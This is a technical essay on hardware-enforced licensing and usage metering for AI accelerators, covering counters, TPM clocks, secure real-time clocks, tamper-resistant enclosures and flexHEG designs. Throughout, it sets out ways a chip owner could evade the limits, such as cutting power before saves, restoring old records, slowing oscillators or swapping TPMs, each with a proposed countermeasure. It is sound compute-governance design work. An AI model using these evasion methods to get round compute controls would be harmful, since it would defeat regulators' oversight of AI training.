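The firmware design relies on a single count, and an attacker who can reach the wires that carry it may be able to freeze it. Petrie concedes that this is difficult to prevent in general. The proposed defense is to compare several readings and cancel the rest of the license if they disagree.

Comparing a chip's operation count with its cycle count limits how far an attacker can slow the cycle counter. The chip can do at most *w* operations per cycle, so a higher recorded ratio means someone has slowed the counter. But AI training often reaches only about 40 percent of a chip's peak speed. On such a job, the attacker could slow the counter to 40 percent of its proper rate before the two counts contradicted each other, and so get up to 2.5 times the allowance. The issuer can compensate by making the allowances smaller.

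When readings disagree, the chip also needs a rule for which one to use. Petrie and Aarne suggest running three copies of the processor that enforces rules on an accelerator and using the majority result, which suits random faults. A usage meter should instead count the highest reading against the license, since an attacker would then have to slow all three counters rather than two. But a single counter that runs too fast would use up an honest owner's license too soon.

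The other readings don't have to come from counters. Petrie and Aarne point out that power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, and an existing prototype of their system takes detailed power measurements. But converting energy into operations requires a calibration. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* describes one that ran the same matrix multiplication back to back, calculated the number of operations from the size of the matrices, and divided the measured energy by that number. An energy meter would need such a figure for every chip model and number format. For cases where nobody trusts the chip's own counters, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses shifts in timing and delays in reading memory as signs that a GPU is busy. These signs correlate with use, which might help an inspector decide where to look, but they are far too loose for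 a chip to tell when its license has run out.

An attacker can also keep the firmware from reading the counter, without changing the count. If the firmware checked the allowance only when a new program started, the owner could avoid the check by running one program that never ends. Petrie suggests tying the check to something that happens often and is hard to switch off. A 32-bit counter at 2 GHz returns to zero every 2.1 seconds, so firmware that misses one reading fails to count 2.1 seconds of use. A counter needs 50 bits to hold 10¹⁵ cycles.

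The blocks in the hardware design count only the operations that pass through them, so a programmer might find a way to compute that avoids every block. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure that each path for data or arithmetic runs through several blocks. A cycle counter doesn't have this weakness, since the clock ticks whichever path the data takes.

Finally, the attacker can let the count reach zero and disable the halt. The firmware paper offers no general defense against this and says the defense depends on the implementation. The 2025 design has no separate halt command to disable, because the logic works only when the block enables it.

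### What a restart costs

Both designs lose the allowance at power-off, so the owner gains nothing by cutting the power and has no stored balance to copy and restore later. This works only if the allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. Memory that has just received power can contain random values, and a random value in a 50-bit counter would give the owner nearly four days of use on average at an H100's speed, after every restart. A disturbance in the power supply might keep the reset circuit from clearing the counter. The designer can guard against this by storing the number twice, once with every bit flipped, and treating any mismatch as zero. Petrie also recommends redundant allowance counters within each block to defend against attackers who edit the circuit.

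This protection penalizes honest owners whose chips restart. Under the firmware design, a chip that restarts at a random moment loses half a license on average, or about three and a half days of use at an H100's speed. Under the hardware design, with two licenses a day, it loses at most 12 hours, but it can't do anything until the issuer has answered its new nonces. If each accelerator in a cluster of 100,000 restarts once a month, for repairs or after a crash, one will need a new license every 26 seconds on average. Couriers can't deliver licenses that fast, so the site would need a permanent link to the issuer or a trusted signing device on the premises, and the license would then hardly be offline.

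Petrie suggests protecting owners from network failures with licenses that last for days, and with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. Longer licenses don't help a chip that has lost power. If the whole cluster goes down, it needs 100 million signatures when it restarts. An issuer that can produce 23,000 a second would take 72 minutes to supply them, even if it had no other customers. If each chip needed only one signature, it would take about four seconds.

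Ordinary power saving could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Chips cut power to unused sections, and a block in one of those sections would lose its allowance each time. To avoid this, the blocks would need a power supply that stays on, which complicates a layout that already has to fit thousands of them. Saving the count through a power cut would remove most of these problems, but only if the owner can't restore an old copy.

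### How close these designs are to working hardware

In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. This is one step above speculative on a four-step scale. Ansari compares three places to put a meter. Many small blocks spread across the chip provide redundancy but are exposed. A single processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but everything depends on it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the accelerator. The chip's existing debugging counters are the cheapest option but the weakest against an attacker, because firmware can reach them. Ansari would use those counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies and the sealed processor for international agreements. Smugglers don't cooperate, so the existing counters are a poor fit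 for enforcing export controls against them.

The closest published work since then is *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), which presents a circuit designed and tested in code for two GPU designs. The circuit shuts off computing on command but does not meter use or expire.

The firmware design should have been quicker to build. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. He thought the design was simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to its graphics cards in 2021, since the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has the necessary security features, but doesn't specify how much protected memory is free. Only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, however, and no law has given it a reason to. According to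 *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), offline licensing does not exist on current hardware and cannot be added later to chips that lack certain firmware.

Owners of chips already in use would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty and of easier approval for future purchases. This might persuade a cloud company, but someone who buys smuggled chips has no warranty and doesn't expect approval. Even after updating, an owner could reinstall the old firmware, which still has a valid signature, until someone raises the minimum version number in the chip's protected memory.

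New hardware would take longer to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer needs one to four years to add such circuits to its leading designs, and that older chips then stay useful for frontier AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, unmetered accelerators would stop being useful for frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034. These chips would still work after that, and as methods for training across mixed hardware improve, an evader could connect them to newer licensed chips to exceed a computing limit without the regulator noticing.

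## Keeping the count through power loss

Under Petrie's firmware design, an honest owner loses half a license on average whenever a chip restarts. A chip can avoid this loss by saving its count. While the chip runs, it keeps the count in working memory, and the firmware periodically copies it to non-volatile memory. When power returns, the firmware loads the saved copy and continues from there. This works for both a usage allowance and a timer of powered-on hours.

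Saving the count also gives the owner two ways to cheat. The owner can cut the power just before each save, so the time since the previous save never counts, or copy the saved data early in the license and write it back later.

### Cutting the power before a save

The firmware can't save the count on every tick, because non-volatile memory wears out. If the memory survives 100,000 writes, saving every four seconds would wear it out in less than five days, while saving every 70 minutes would take 13 years. Spreading the writes over many memory cells extends both times, but the designer still has to choose an interval between saves.

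If saves are *S* minutes apart, a power failure *t* minutes after a save leaves the saved count *t* minutes short. An accidental failure loses *S*/2 minutes on average, which hardly matters to the issuer. But an owner who cuts the power just before every save gains almost *S* minutes each time, and the saved count never advances.

After an unclean shutdown, meaning a loss of power without warning, the firmware adds a full interval, *S*, to the time used, because some running time may be missing from the count. The missing time, *t*, is at most *S*, so the owner never gains extra time by cutting the power.

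After a restart, the firmware must save the count, including the time charged for the power loss, before it lets the chip compute. If it keeps the updated count only in working memory, the owner can cut the power again before the next save. The firmware will then load the old count and arrive at the same updated count, so a thousand runs will use up no more of the license than one.

The firmware can also deduct *S* minutes from the saved allowance before permitting *S* minutes of computing. On an orderly shutdown, it adds the unused minutes back. It has to stop the compute units before saving the new total, or the owner could get those minutes back and keep computing.

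### Restoring an old copy

Deducting lost time from the license doesn't stop an owner who can write to the memory that holds the count. If the record is in flash on the circuit board, the owner can copy it on the first day of a 180-day license, restore that copy on day 179, and have 179 days left again.

If the firmware signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip, the owner can't edit the record but can still replace it with an older copy. The signature on the first day's record stays valid after the firmware has written newer records. Encryption doesn't prevent this either, since the owner can copy a record without being able to read it. Petrie points out the same weakness in a signed list of used licenses.

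*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) describes how a customer can spend the same balance twice in an offline payment system. The customer's device holds a signed balance, which the customer spends in one shop, restores from an old copy and spends again in another. The second shop can tell that the balance is authentic but not that it is out of date. The paper concludes that an offline system can't prevent this without some trusted memory in the customer's device.

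That memory can be very small because it needs to hold only a monotonic counter, a number that can go up but never down. Sarmenta and colleagues require that the counter keep its value without power, that no sequence of commands return it to an earlier value, and that simultaneous commands take effect one at a time.

Each time the firmware saves the count, it raises the counter by one and includes the new number in the signed record. When the chip starts, the firmware compares the number in the record with the counter. An old copy has a lower number, so the firmware rejects it. The record can stay in flash that the owner can overwrite.

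The design also has to handle a power failure between the two steps. If the firmware raises the counter first and the power fails before it writes the record, no record will match the counter, and the chip will stop working even for an honest owner. It is better to write the new record first, in a second slot, and then raise the counter. Whichever record matches the counter is the current one. If the firmware deducts time before the chip uses it, the owner gains nothing by cutting the power between these steps, because the chip hasn't yet done the work that the new record counts.

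If the counter is in a separate component on the circuit board, the owner can intercept its replies. In the MIT design, each request to the counter includes a nonce and the counter signs its reply, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The accelerator would also have to accept replies only from its original counter, or the owner could install a new one and restart the count.

### Sharing one counter among many records

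In 2006, version 1.2 of the TPM standard required only four secure counters, and software could increment only one of them between reboots. A server with eight accelerators might need eight counters, one for each license record. Sarmenta and colleagues showed how to implement many "virtual" counters with one physical counter.

The simpler method keeps a log. Raising any virtual counter raises the physical counter by one, and the TPM signs a statement of which virtual counter went up and the new physical reading, which becomes that virtual counter's value. A virtual counter's values may therefore have gaps, such as 17, 23, 40, but it can still be used to detect old copies because that only requires that no value ever repeats.

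To prove the current value of one virtual counter, the owner's computer supplies the signed statement of that counter's last increase, every statement the TPM has signed since, and a fresh signed reading of the physical counter. The accelerator checks that no physical counter value is missing from the sequence and that none of the later statements concerns its own virtual counter. If the owner withholds the latest increase, the accelerator will find a gap.

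The log can get long. If eight accelerators share a counter, each saves every 70 minutes, and one is off for a month, the other seven will raise the counter about 4,300 times. When the eighth accelerator is turned back on, it will have to check the logged statement for each increase.

The MIT group's other method arranges the virtual counters in a hash tree, the structure that could also reduce the signing load for Petrie's security blocks. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of counters, so eight counters need about three steps and a million need about 20. This method required new TPM commands.

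With either method, the owner can still delete the log or destroy the counter. Sarmenta and colleagues considered this a minor threat to a payment system, because customers who destroy their counters can't spend their money. A license works the same way, provided the accelerator refuses to run when it can't confirm the counter's value.

### Counting with fuses

An accelerator can have an on-chip counter made from one-way fuses, with the number of burned fuses as the count. No exposed wires run between the counter and the firmware. But Petrie expected existing chips to have tens or hundreds of spare bits, which would run out quickly if the chip burned one at every save.

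New chips could have more antifuses for storing a count. In one variant of the hardware off-switch, Petrie replaces the random nonce with a block number and a count of licenses used, and the block stores the count in antifuses. Daily licenses over five years would need 1,825 bits, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000. A weekly count over the same period would need about 260 bits.

If the chip burns a fuse after each week of use and records the days in between in ordinary flash, the owner could run it for six days, restore the record from the start of the week and run it for six more, without ever triggering the next fuse. To prevent this, the firmware would have to burn a fuse at the start of each week and count the whole week as used.

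A refund for an orderly shutdown would then use one fuse, and charging for the rest of the week at the next start would use another. An owner who shuts the chip down properly once a month would use about 120 fuses this way over five years, on top of the 260. If the chip crashes, the owner loses the rest of the week, or three and a half days on average. A daily tick would cut the average loss to half a day but use seven times as many fuses. Whatever the interval, the chip must stop accepting licenses once it has no fuses left.

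Burning an antifuse takes a higher voltage than the rest of the chip uses. Petrie warns that if this voltage comes from outside the chip, the owner may be able to disable the supply. An on-chip charge pump, a circuit that raises the voltage, would be harder to reach, and several security blocks could share one. The firmware should also read each antifuse after burning it and block computation if it hasn't changed.

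Fuses are better suited to storing a counter than a secret key. Zonenberg et al. (2025) used a focused ion beam to read the data in a widely used type of antifuse memory, which manufacturers had advertised as especially hard to read. Reading a counter does no harm, because the owner is allowed to know how many fuses have burned. But if the chip keeps the key that signs its saved records in the same kind of memory, an attacker who extracts the key can sign a record with a full allowance and the current fuse count. Giving every chip its own key would force the attacker to repeat the extraction on each one.

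### Keeping the latest time ever seen

If a license ends on a date, the chip saves a time instead of an allowance. The simplest protection is to store the latest time the chip has accepted and never let its clock fall below that time. The chip can raise this minimum whenever it receives a trustworthy date, such as the issue date of a new license, the release date of signed firmware or a signed time stamp. After installing a license issued in June, an owner can't set the clock back to March.

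The stored time needs the same protection as a stored allowance, or the owner can restore an earlier time. The firmware can tie it to a monotonic counter, or keep a coarse version of it in fuses, such as the number of weeks since the factory shipped the chip.

This rule prevents a clock from going backward but does not advance it while the chip is off. If the chip has no other source of time, the clock resumes from the time at which the owner switched the chip off, even after a year on a shelf.

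Errors in the other direction are permanent. If a faulty server signs a message with the date 2062, the chip will treat every license as expired for the next few decades. The designer could require special approval from the issuer for any jump longer than, say, a year. The chip must not run while it waits for approval, because a chip that kept running on the old date would give its owner extra time.

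### The timer in a TPM

The TPM standard follows the latest-time rule and also shows how an owner can get around it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the standard and published *TPM 2.0 Library* version 185 in March 2026, but servers built for the H100 predate that version. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the current edition when the H100 came out, gives a TPM five values for keeping track of time.

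| Value | What it records | When it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds since the timing circuit last received power | To zero whenever that circuit loses power |
| Clock | Milliseconds counted while powered, carried over from one start to the next; software can set it forward | To zero when someone clears the TPM for a new owner; to the last saved value after an unclean shutdown |
| resetCount | Full resets of the TPM | To zero when someone clears the TPM |
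| restartCount | Returns from sleep or hibernation, and certain secure software launches, since the last full reset | To zero at every full reset |
| Safe | Whether Clock is certain not to repeat a reading it has already reported | To "no" after an unclean shutdown, until the next save |

The manual page for *tpm2_readclock*, a tpm2-tools command that prints these values, gives a sample reading with Time and Clock both at 13,673,142 milliseconds, or about 3.8 hours, and no resets. If the owner shut that TPM down properly and switched it on again, Time would restart at zero, and Clock would continue from about 3.8 hours.

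Anyone with the right password can set Clock forward, but the reference code in Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014) rejects any value lower than the current one. If the TPM can't write to its non-volatile memory, the code stops Clock, and every function that depends on it returns an error. An owner can therefore freeze the timer by blocking the writes, but a license check that needs a reading from it will fail.

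The TPM must save Clock to nonvolatile memory at least once every 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. The standard allows such a long interval to reduce wear on the memory. Before an orderly shutdown, software sends a command that makes the TPM save the exact value.

Suppose an owner runs a server for 69 minutes, cuts the power before Clock is saved again, and needs 10 minutes to restart. Clock resumes from the same saved value every time, so a six-month license never ends, and the server still runs 87 percent of the time. Over 180 days this takes about 3,300 power cuts, which a switch on the rack's power supply can make automatically. A training job has to save its progress about once an hour. According to the 2019 standard, an owner can use this method to "effectively stop the passage of time".

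Deducting 70 minutes from the license after every unclean shutdown would remove the gain, because the owner would lose 70 minutes to get 69. An honest owner whose server crashes once a month would lose about 35 extra minutes each time, or three and a half hours over 180 days, which is 0.08 percent of the license.

After a power failure, the TPM doesn't advance Clock to cover time it may not have saved, because repeated failures would push Clock ahead of the real time, and nobody could set it back. The standard does make this kind of adjustment for "hybrid" counters, which software can raise too often for the TPM to save every increase. After an unclean shutdown, the TPM sets the counter to the highest value it could have reached before the next save. In the standard's example, a saved value of 95,137 becomes 98,303.

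A designer could build a timer from such a counter by raising it once a second. If the TPM saved it every 4,096 counts, as in the example, the saves would be 68 minutes apart, almost the same interval as Clock's. But trusted firmware would have to raise the counter, because an owner's program could stop doing so.

The accelerator's firmware could also add 70 minutes to the Clock reading for each reset since the license began, because the TPM can sign a statement that contains both Clock and resetCount. Alternatively, the license could limit the number of resets. The standard suggests a similar rule that allows access to a protected object for 20 minutes or two reboots. A license for 4,320 hours and at most 20 resets would give the owner less than a day of extra running time from power cuts.

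The firmware should deduct time from the license for every reset, including those that follow an orderly shutdown. An owner could send the shutdown command just after the server starts, then keep the accelerators running without using the TPM. If the power goes off before the next regular save and before any command uses Clock, the TPM treats the shutdown as orderly. Clock then resumes from its value when the owner sent the command, losing up to 70 minutes. The Safe flag can still read "yes" because it guarantees only that Clock won't repeat a value it has already reported. The firmware also has to check restartCount at every start, since returning from hibernation raises that number instead of resetCount, and a later reset clears it.

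Clock can also keep the wrong time without any power loss. The standard allows it to run up to 15 percent fast or slow, and software can adjust the rate by a similar amount, for a total error of up to 32.5 percent. A six-month license would last 267 days on a timer running 32.5 percent slow. Even without that adjustment, a TPM running 15 percent slow would let the license overrun by more than 30 days, because staying within that limit requires at least 86 percent of proper speed.

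The owner of the server can also clear the TPM, which sets both Clock and resetCount to zero. Clearing is meant for passing a computer to a new owner, and it destroys the previous owner's keys. According to the standard, zeroing Clock is harmless if clearing also destroys whatever the time limit was protecting. A license would therefore have to depend on a key that clearing destroys, so that an owner who reset the timer would also lose the license.

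### Testing Foster's claim about Nvidia's modules

The TPM that Foster wants to use for the six-month license is supposed to be inside Nvidia's GPU modules, but Nvidia's documents describe one in the server that the GPUs are attached to. Nvidia's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* gives instructions for replacing the TPM in the DGX H100 and H200, the company's own eight-accelerator servers. To reach it, a technician shuts down the system, unplugs the cables, slides out the motherboard tray and takes off its lid.

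The product brief for Nvidia's H100 GPU, which Petrie quotes, mentions a CEC, a chip that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start. According to an Nvidia customer notice, the CEC is an external root of trust, a component that the rest of the security system relies on, and the primary root of trust is embedded in the GPU. Because of a shortage of CEC chips, Nvidia decided to offer some data-center products without one. Those products still refuse outdated firmware, so the CEC can't be the only component that blocks it.

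A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* lists the order of components in the H100's chain of trust. The CEC comes first if the product has one, followed by three small processors on the H100 itself, called FSP, GSP and SEC2. Foster may have meant these components or the server's TPM, but neither the notice nor the reply describes the CEC or the three processors as a TPM or mentions a timer that survives a loss of power.

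A TPM can't switch off a GPU. Sarmenta and colleagues note that it is a passive component that acts only when the computer's main processor sends it a command. The accelerator's firmware would have to request a signed time from the TPM through software that the owner controls, and keep the chip from running without an answer.

The owner could also move the accelerators to a server with a different TPM, or replace the TPM by following the manual. If each replacement takes two hours, a thief with 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers would need 2,500 hours of labor, a little more than one technician's working year. To prevent both, the firmware would have to accept answers from only one particular TPM, but then an honest owner whose TPM failed would need a new license.

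Nvidia could probably do better with the components already in its GPUs. The kind of protected memory that holds the minimum firmware version could also hold a license count. Nvidia's signed firmware could keep the time and deduct license time after unclean shutdowns. If little of that memory is free, though, the firmware might have to go weeks between saves.

Either timer would measure six months of powered-on time, so a thief could still store the accelerator and use the rest of its license later. Under the TPM standard, software is supposed to set Clock forward after each start to make up for time without power. That works in a company whose IT department manages the machines, but a smuggler has no reason to do it. To end Foster's license on a particular date, the accelerator would need another source of time.

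## Running a clock while the chip is switched off

The most direct way to make a license end on a date is to give the accelerator a clock with its own battery. Nearly every computer already has one. Intel (2026) describes the clock in its Core Series 3 processors, which runs on a battery while the computer is off, as compatible with an old Motorola part, the MC146818B. But the computer's owner can set that clock to any date. A license needs what engineers call a secure real-time clock, which has the same parts placed where the owner can't reach them without stopping the chip.

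### A crystal, a counter and a battery

The clock usually keeps time with a quartz crystal that vibrates 32,768 times a second. Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, a row of fifteen circuits that each halve the rate produces one pulse a second, and a counter adds up the pulses. A 28-bit counter runs for 8.5 years before it returns to zero. If the clock draws one microampere, a common 220 milliampere-hour coin cell could power it for 25 years in theory, though the cell will wear out sooner.

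A typical crystal is accurate to about 20 parts per million, so the clock gains or loses up to 10.5 minutes a year. These crystals also run slow when they are much warmer or colder than room temperature, losing about 22 more minutes a year at 60 °C, but neither error matters to a license.

A chip can also produce the pulses with an oscillator built into its own silicon. Microchip's data sheet *CEC1712 Cryptographic Embedded Controller* covers a small security processor that checks a board's firmware at startup, and it lists the built-in oscillator as accurate to 2 percent. At that accuracy, the clock could drift 7.3 days in a year, or 3.6 days over a 180-day license, which is well within a 30-day overrun limit. Over five years without correction, it could fall 36 days behind, but a chip that follows the latest-time rule will catch up at every renewal, when it reads the new license's issue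 date. A fast clock is harder to fix, because the chip has to accept an earlier date.

An internal oscillator is less accurate than a crystal, but it is probably the better choice for a license timer because a crystal sits outside the chip, where an owner can replace it with a signal generator. One of the CEC1712's two crystal pins is designed to accept an outside signal. If that signal stops, a detector switches the chip to its internal oscillator, so cutting the wire doesn't freeze the clock. But the detector only checks for activity, so an owner could slow the clock by supplying a slow signal, without triggering the switch.

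### Who may set the clock

The safest counter is one that nobody can set. It starts when the factory connects the battery and counts seconds until the battery fails. The chip gets the date by adding the count to a separately stored starting time. If the factory connected the battery on January 1, 2027, a count of 10,000,000 seconds puts the date at April 26. Changing the date requires replacing the starting time, and the chip accepts a new one only with a valid signature.

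Similarly, Intel's protected clock lets each trusted program on the platform set its own time without affecting the time set by others. On an accelerator, this separation would stop the owner's software from changing the license's date when it adjusts its own.

The factory could write the first starting time and then burn a fuse that disables the command it used. After that, anyone who can move a chip's date back can in effect issue licenses, since setting the clock back a year extends the license by a year. If four of six governments have to sign a license, as in Foster's plan, the same four should have to sign any backward change. Moving the date forward can only shorten a license, so one signature might be enough, except for very long jumps, which need special approval. Each message that changes the date should, like a license, name one chip and respond to a fresh nonce.

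As with the regulator's license key, whoever signs the firmware can also change who may set the clock.

### When the battery dies or someone removes it

Many clocks reset to a fixed date after losing power. Suppose a license timer did this, with a factory date of January 1, 2027, and the license ended on June 30, 2027. In 2029, the owner could take the battery out and put it back, and the clock would read January 1, 2027. The license would then have six months left, and the owner could repeat this as often as they liked.

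Resuming from the last saved date is better, but the chip would still not count a year in storage. It should instead treat the time as unknown and refuse to compute until it receives a signed message with the current time.

The chip has to detect when its clock has stopped. The CEC1712 resets its battery-powered registers when main power returns and the battery is below about 1.25 volts, or when someone fits a new cell while main power is off. A designer can add a second check by storing a random number in the same battery-powered memory as the count and copying it into the license record. If the battery fails, the random number is lost, and the mismatch with the record shows that the count restarted.

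An owner might lower the battery voltage just enough to stop the oscillator, and with it the count, while the random number stays in memory. Many commercial clock chips set a flag when their oscillator stops, and the firmware should respond to that flag as it would to a dead battery.

Honest owners will have dead batteries too. Main power can run the clock while the accelerator is on, so a dead cell does no harm until the next power cut, which can affect many chips at once. If 2 percent of the cells in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators have died unnoticed, a building-wide outage leaves 2,000 chips that won't restart without a signed message. A limit of one wrongful stop per 1,000 chips a year would allow this cluster 100 a year, so the outage would use up 20 years' worth. The firmware should therefore measure the battery regularly and warn the owner early.

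Replacing a cell can also lose the time. The CEC1712 would keep its clock running through a swap if main power stayed on, but Microchip recommends removing all power first. A technician who follows that advice must then request a signed time for every chip. To avoid this, a license timer would need a design that supports replacement with the power on, such as a second battery holder.

A designer who finds a complete stop too harsh could give each license a small emergency allowance, say 24 hours of running, for use when the date is unknown. The chip would have to record the use of this allowance in memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. Otherwise the owner could get a new allowance every day by removing the battery.

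### Putting the clock inside a sealed case

If the chip stops working whenever it loses track of the time, the owner gains nothing by removing the battery, so the battery can sit outside the protected area, where a technician can replace it. The oscillator must be inside that area because an owner could slow it to extend the license without leaving an obvious sign. The counter, the memory that holds the starting time, and any wires that carry the date to the accelerator also need protection.

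Hardware security modules, like those that would guard the issuer's signing keys, protect similar parts. The better ones surround the electronics with a fine conductive mesh. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance and erases the keys if a drill or probe disturbs the mesh. A battery powers the circuit while the device is unplugged. Card terminals in shops use the same principle, with a small battery that keeps the tamper switches working and the keys stored overnight.

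Erasing a key can also protect a clock. The clock signs every reading with a key shared with one accelerator, and the accelerator ignores unsigned readings. Opening the case to reach the oscillator erases the key, so the accelerator no longer accepts the clock. Every chip needs its own key, as with the key that signs saved records.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated level 4, the strictest level of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such devices. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model was broken. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get into the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That uncertainty matters more to a regulator worried about states than to one worried about smugglers.

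The sensors also shorten battery life. If they draw 20 microamperes, a coin cell that could run the clock alone for decades lasts about 15 months, so the designer needs a larger battery or a replacement schedule.

An accelerator is much harder to seal than a security module because it gives off so much heat. Nvidia's B200 can produce 1,200 watts. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculated that a 700-watt chip behind two centimeters of copper would run about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the case. A designer who only needs to protect a clock could seal just the clock and a small processor, which stay cool. The accelerator would then need a change to its firmware or circuits so that it runs only with its own clock module. Alternatively, the manufacturer could put the oscillator and counter on the accelerator die and add a pin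 for the battery, so that an attacker would have to edit the chip to reach them.

### Clocks in the flexHEG proposals

The designs that most clearly require such a clock are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). They would put a small trusted processor next to each accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant case, to enforce whatever rules governments agree on. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, lists requiring a non-expired license as one possible rule. It calls for a real-time clock that is covered by tamper detection and resists clock-specific attacks.

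The memo's approach also needs power that doesn't depend on the owner. The memo suggests batteries, or a power supply during shipping like those used for refrigerated goods. In its most drastic option, the chip carries a charge of nanothermite, a powder that burns hot enough to destroy it, and a circuit keeps the powder from igniting. When the circuit loses power, the powder ignites.

The longer report by Petrie and colleagues, dated August 23, 2024, makes secure timekeeping one of its 18 objectives and treats it as nearly solved, because the trusted processor will already have a battery and tamper sensors that would also protect the clock. This holds for the design they describe, in which the accelerator is permanently disabled if anyone opens the case or the battery runs out.

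If the clock failure is recoverable, the 2,000 accelerators with dead cells from the earlier example need a signed message after an outage. If losing the battery destroys the chip, the same outage destroys about $60 million of hardware at $30,000 each. Petrie and colleagues would allow a battery outside the case so that owners can replace it. They also require a tolerable rate of false alarms but do not say how low it must be. For license timing alone, a designer could have the chip erase the time when the battery fails and disable itself only after signs of a break-in.

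As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still want the trusted processor to have a reliable real-time clock, but for the first version they now recommend a case that shows evidence of tampering without responding to it, because it would be quicker to build. They note that such a case probably needs no battery. Without one, the clock loses the power supply and sensors that the 2024 report's design relied on. The list of features for the processor includes a random number generator, protected memory and glitch protection but no clock, so a team building from this list would have to add one.

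### Intel's trusted clock and why it disappeared

For several years, Intel sold a protected clock that computer programs could use. SGX, a security feature of some Intel processors, lets a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that the operating system can't read or alter. An enclave that enforces a time limit has much the same problem as a license check, because the computer's owner controls the operating system and can change the time it reports.

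Intel solved this with the management engine, a separate small processor in the chipset with a battery-backed clock and storage that resists replay of old data. An enclave could request the time through a second enclave, supplied by Intel, that had a secure channel to the management engine. According to Intel, programs could use the service to calculate how long a secret should stay valid, which is nearly the same as timing a license. *SvTPM* (2019), a design for a software TPM in cloud computers, notes that the service also worked offline and counted in seconds.

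Each reading came with a number, which Intel called a nonce, that stayed the same until the clock was reset. If two readings had the same number, the difference between them was the elapsed time. If the numbers differed, the clock had been reset, and the program could not tell from the readings how much time had passed.

The service had a weakness that a license timer would share. A developer named SunnySun asked on Intel's support forum whether the operating system could distort the measured time by delaying the messages. Intel recommended comparing the identifying numbers, which reveals a reset clock but not a late answer. If an accelerator kept computing while it waited, its owner could hold back the answer for months. The accelerator should therefore stop computing if no answer arrives within a set number of cycles.

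Intel removed the service from Linux computers beginning with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit. Intel's support staff told another developer, Jangid, that servers are the biggest market for SGX and almost none of them contain this management engine. They confirmed that the decision was commercial and not a response to a security problem. They also said that Intel no longer supported the service on any platform, but their reply to SunnySun and Intel's own articles describe the counter functions as still available on Windows 10. According to the reply to SunnySun, computer makers had to accept a license for the service. They could do this for Windows, which they install at the factory, but not for Linux. Intel (2026) expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX software by the end of 2026.

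For Linux servers, Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* offers no trusted clock and suggests a remote time source or the TPM instead. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trustworthy clocks, describes two substitutes that researchers have built. TimeSeal protects SGX's timing functions against delays. T3E uses the TPM's counters, so it stops keeping time when the power goes off, as the TPM's timer does. Neither includes a secure way to synchronize with an outside clock.

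Intel's experience suggests that a tamper-resistant clock is cheap enough to put in a laptop, but that a manufacturer will drop it if too few customers use it. Accelerator buyers have even less reason to want a clock whose purpose is to stop their chips, so a manufacturer would probably add one only if a law or export rule required it.

Intel warns developers that a computer without a coin cell, even on Intel's own platforms, may lose power to its protected clock more than ten times over its life, and that such computers have no persistent time.

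### What AI boards have now

Nvidia calls the chip that checks the H100's firmware the CEC, the same prefix Microchip uses for its security controllers. If Nvidia uses a Microchip part, the model matters for a license timer because the CEC1712 has a battery-powered clock, while Microchip (2022) lists none for the newer CEC173x family.

| Feature | CEC1712 | CEC173x |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time clock | Yes, battery-powered | None listed |
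| Memory that a battery preserves | 64 bytes | None listed |
| Source of the 32 kHz signal | Crystal, outside signal or internal oscillator | Internal oscillator or outside signal |
| One-time programmable memory | 288 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| Temperature and voltage tamper sensors | None listed | In the CEC1736 model |

The newer parts resist physical attacks better, but they are worse at keeping time because they have no battery pin and their longest hibernation timer runs for 128 minutes.

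A board with a CEC1712 may still not keep time while it is switched off. Microchip requires power at the chip's battery pin whenever the main supply is on, and its recommended circuit feeds the pin from the main supply through a diode. A board maker with no use for the clock could therefore leave out the coin cell, and the clock would start over at every power-up. The name CEC is not enough to identify the chip or establish whether its clock has a battery, but an engineer with an H100 board could determine both by reading the part number and tracing the battery pin. A license scheme that relied on the CEC would also not cover Nvidia products that lack one.

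If the board has a CEC1712 and a coin cell, Nvidia could build a modest license clock from them. The controller's 64 bytes of battery-backed memory would hold a 32-byte key, a starting time and a random number, and the controller can already compute signatures. The clock's crystal and the wires to the GPU would still be exposed on the board, so this design would be more effective with owners who don't want to be caught tampering than with smugglers.

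### Timing an outage without a battery

A chip with no battery can still estimate how long it has been off by measuring something that fades at a known rate. The simplest version charges a capacitor while the chip is on. When the power goes off, the charge leaks away, and the voltage after a time *t* is

*V* = *V*₀ × e^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *V*₀ is the starting voltage and *τ* is a constant that depends on the circuit. When power returns, the chip measures *V* and solves for *t*. With a *τ* of one hour, 37 percent of the voltage remains after an hour and 0.7 percent after five hours. Soon after that, the capacitor looks empty, and the chip can only tell that the outage lasted at least that long.

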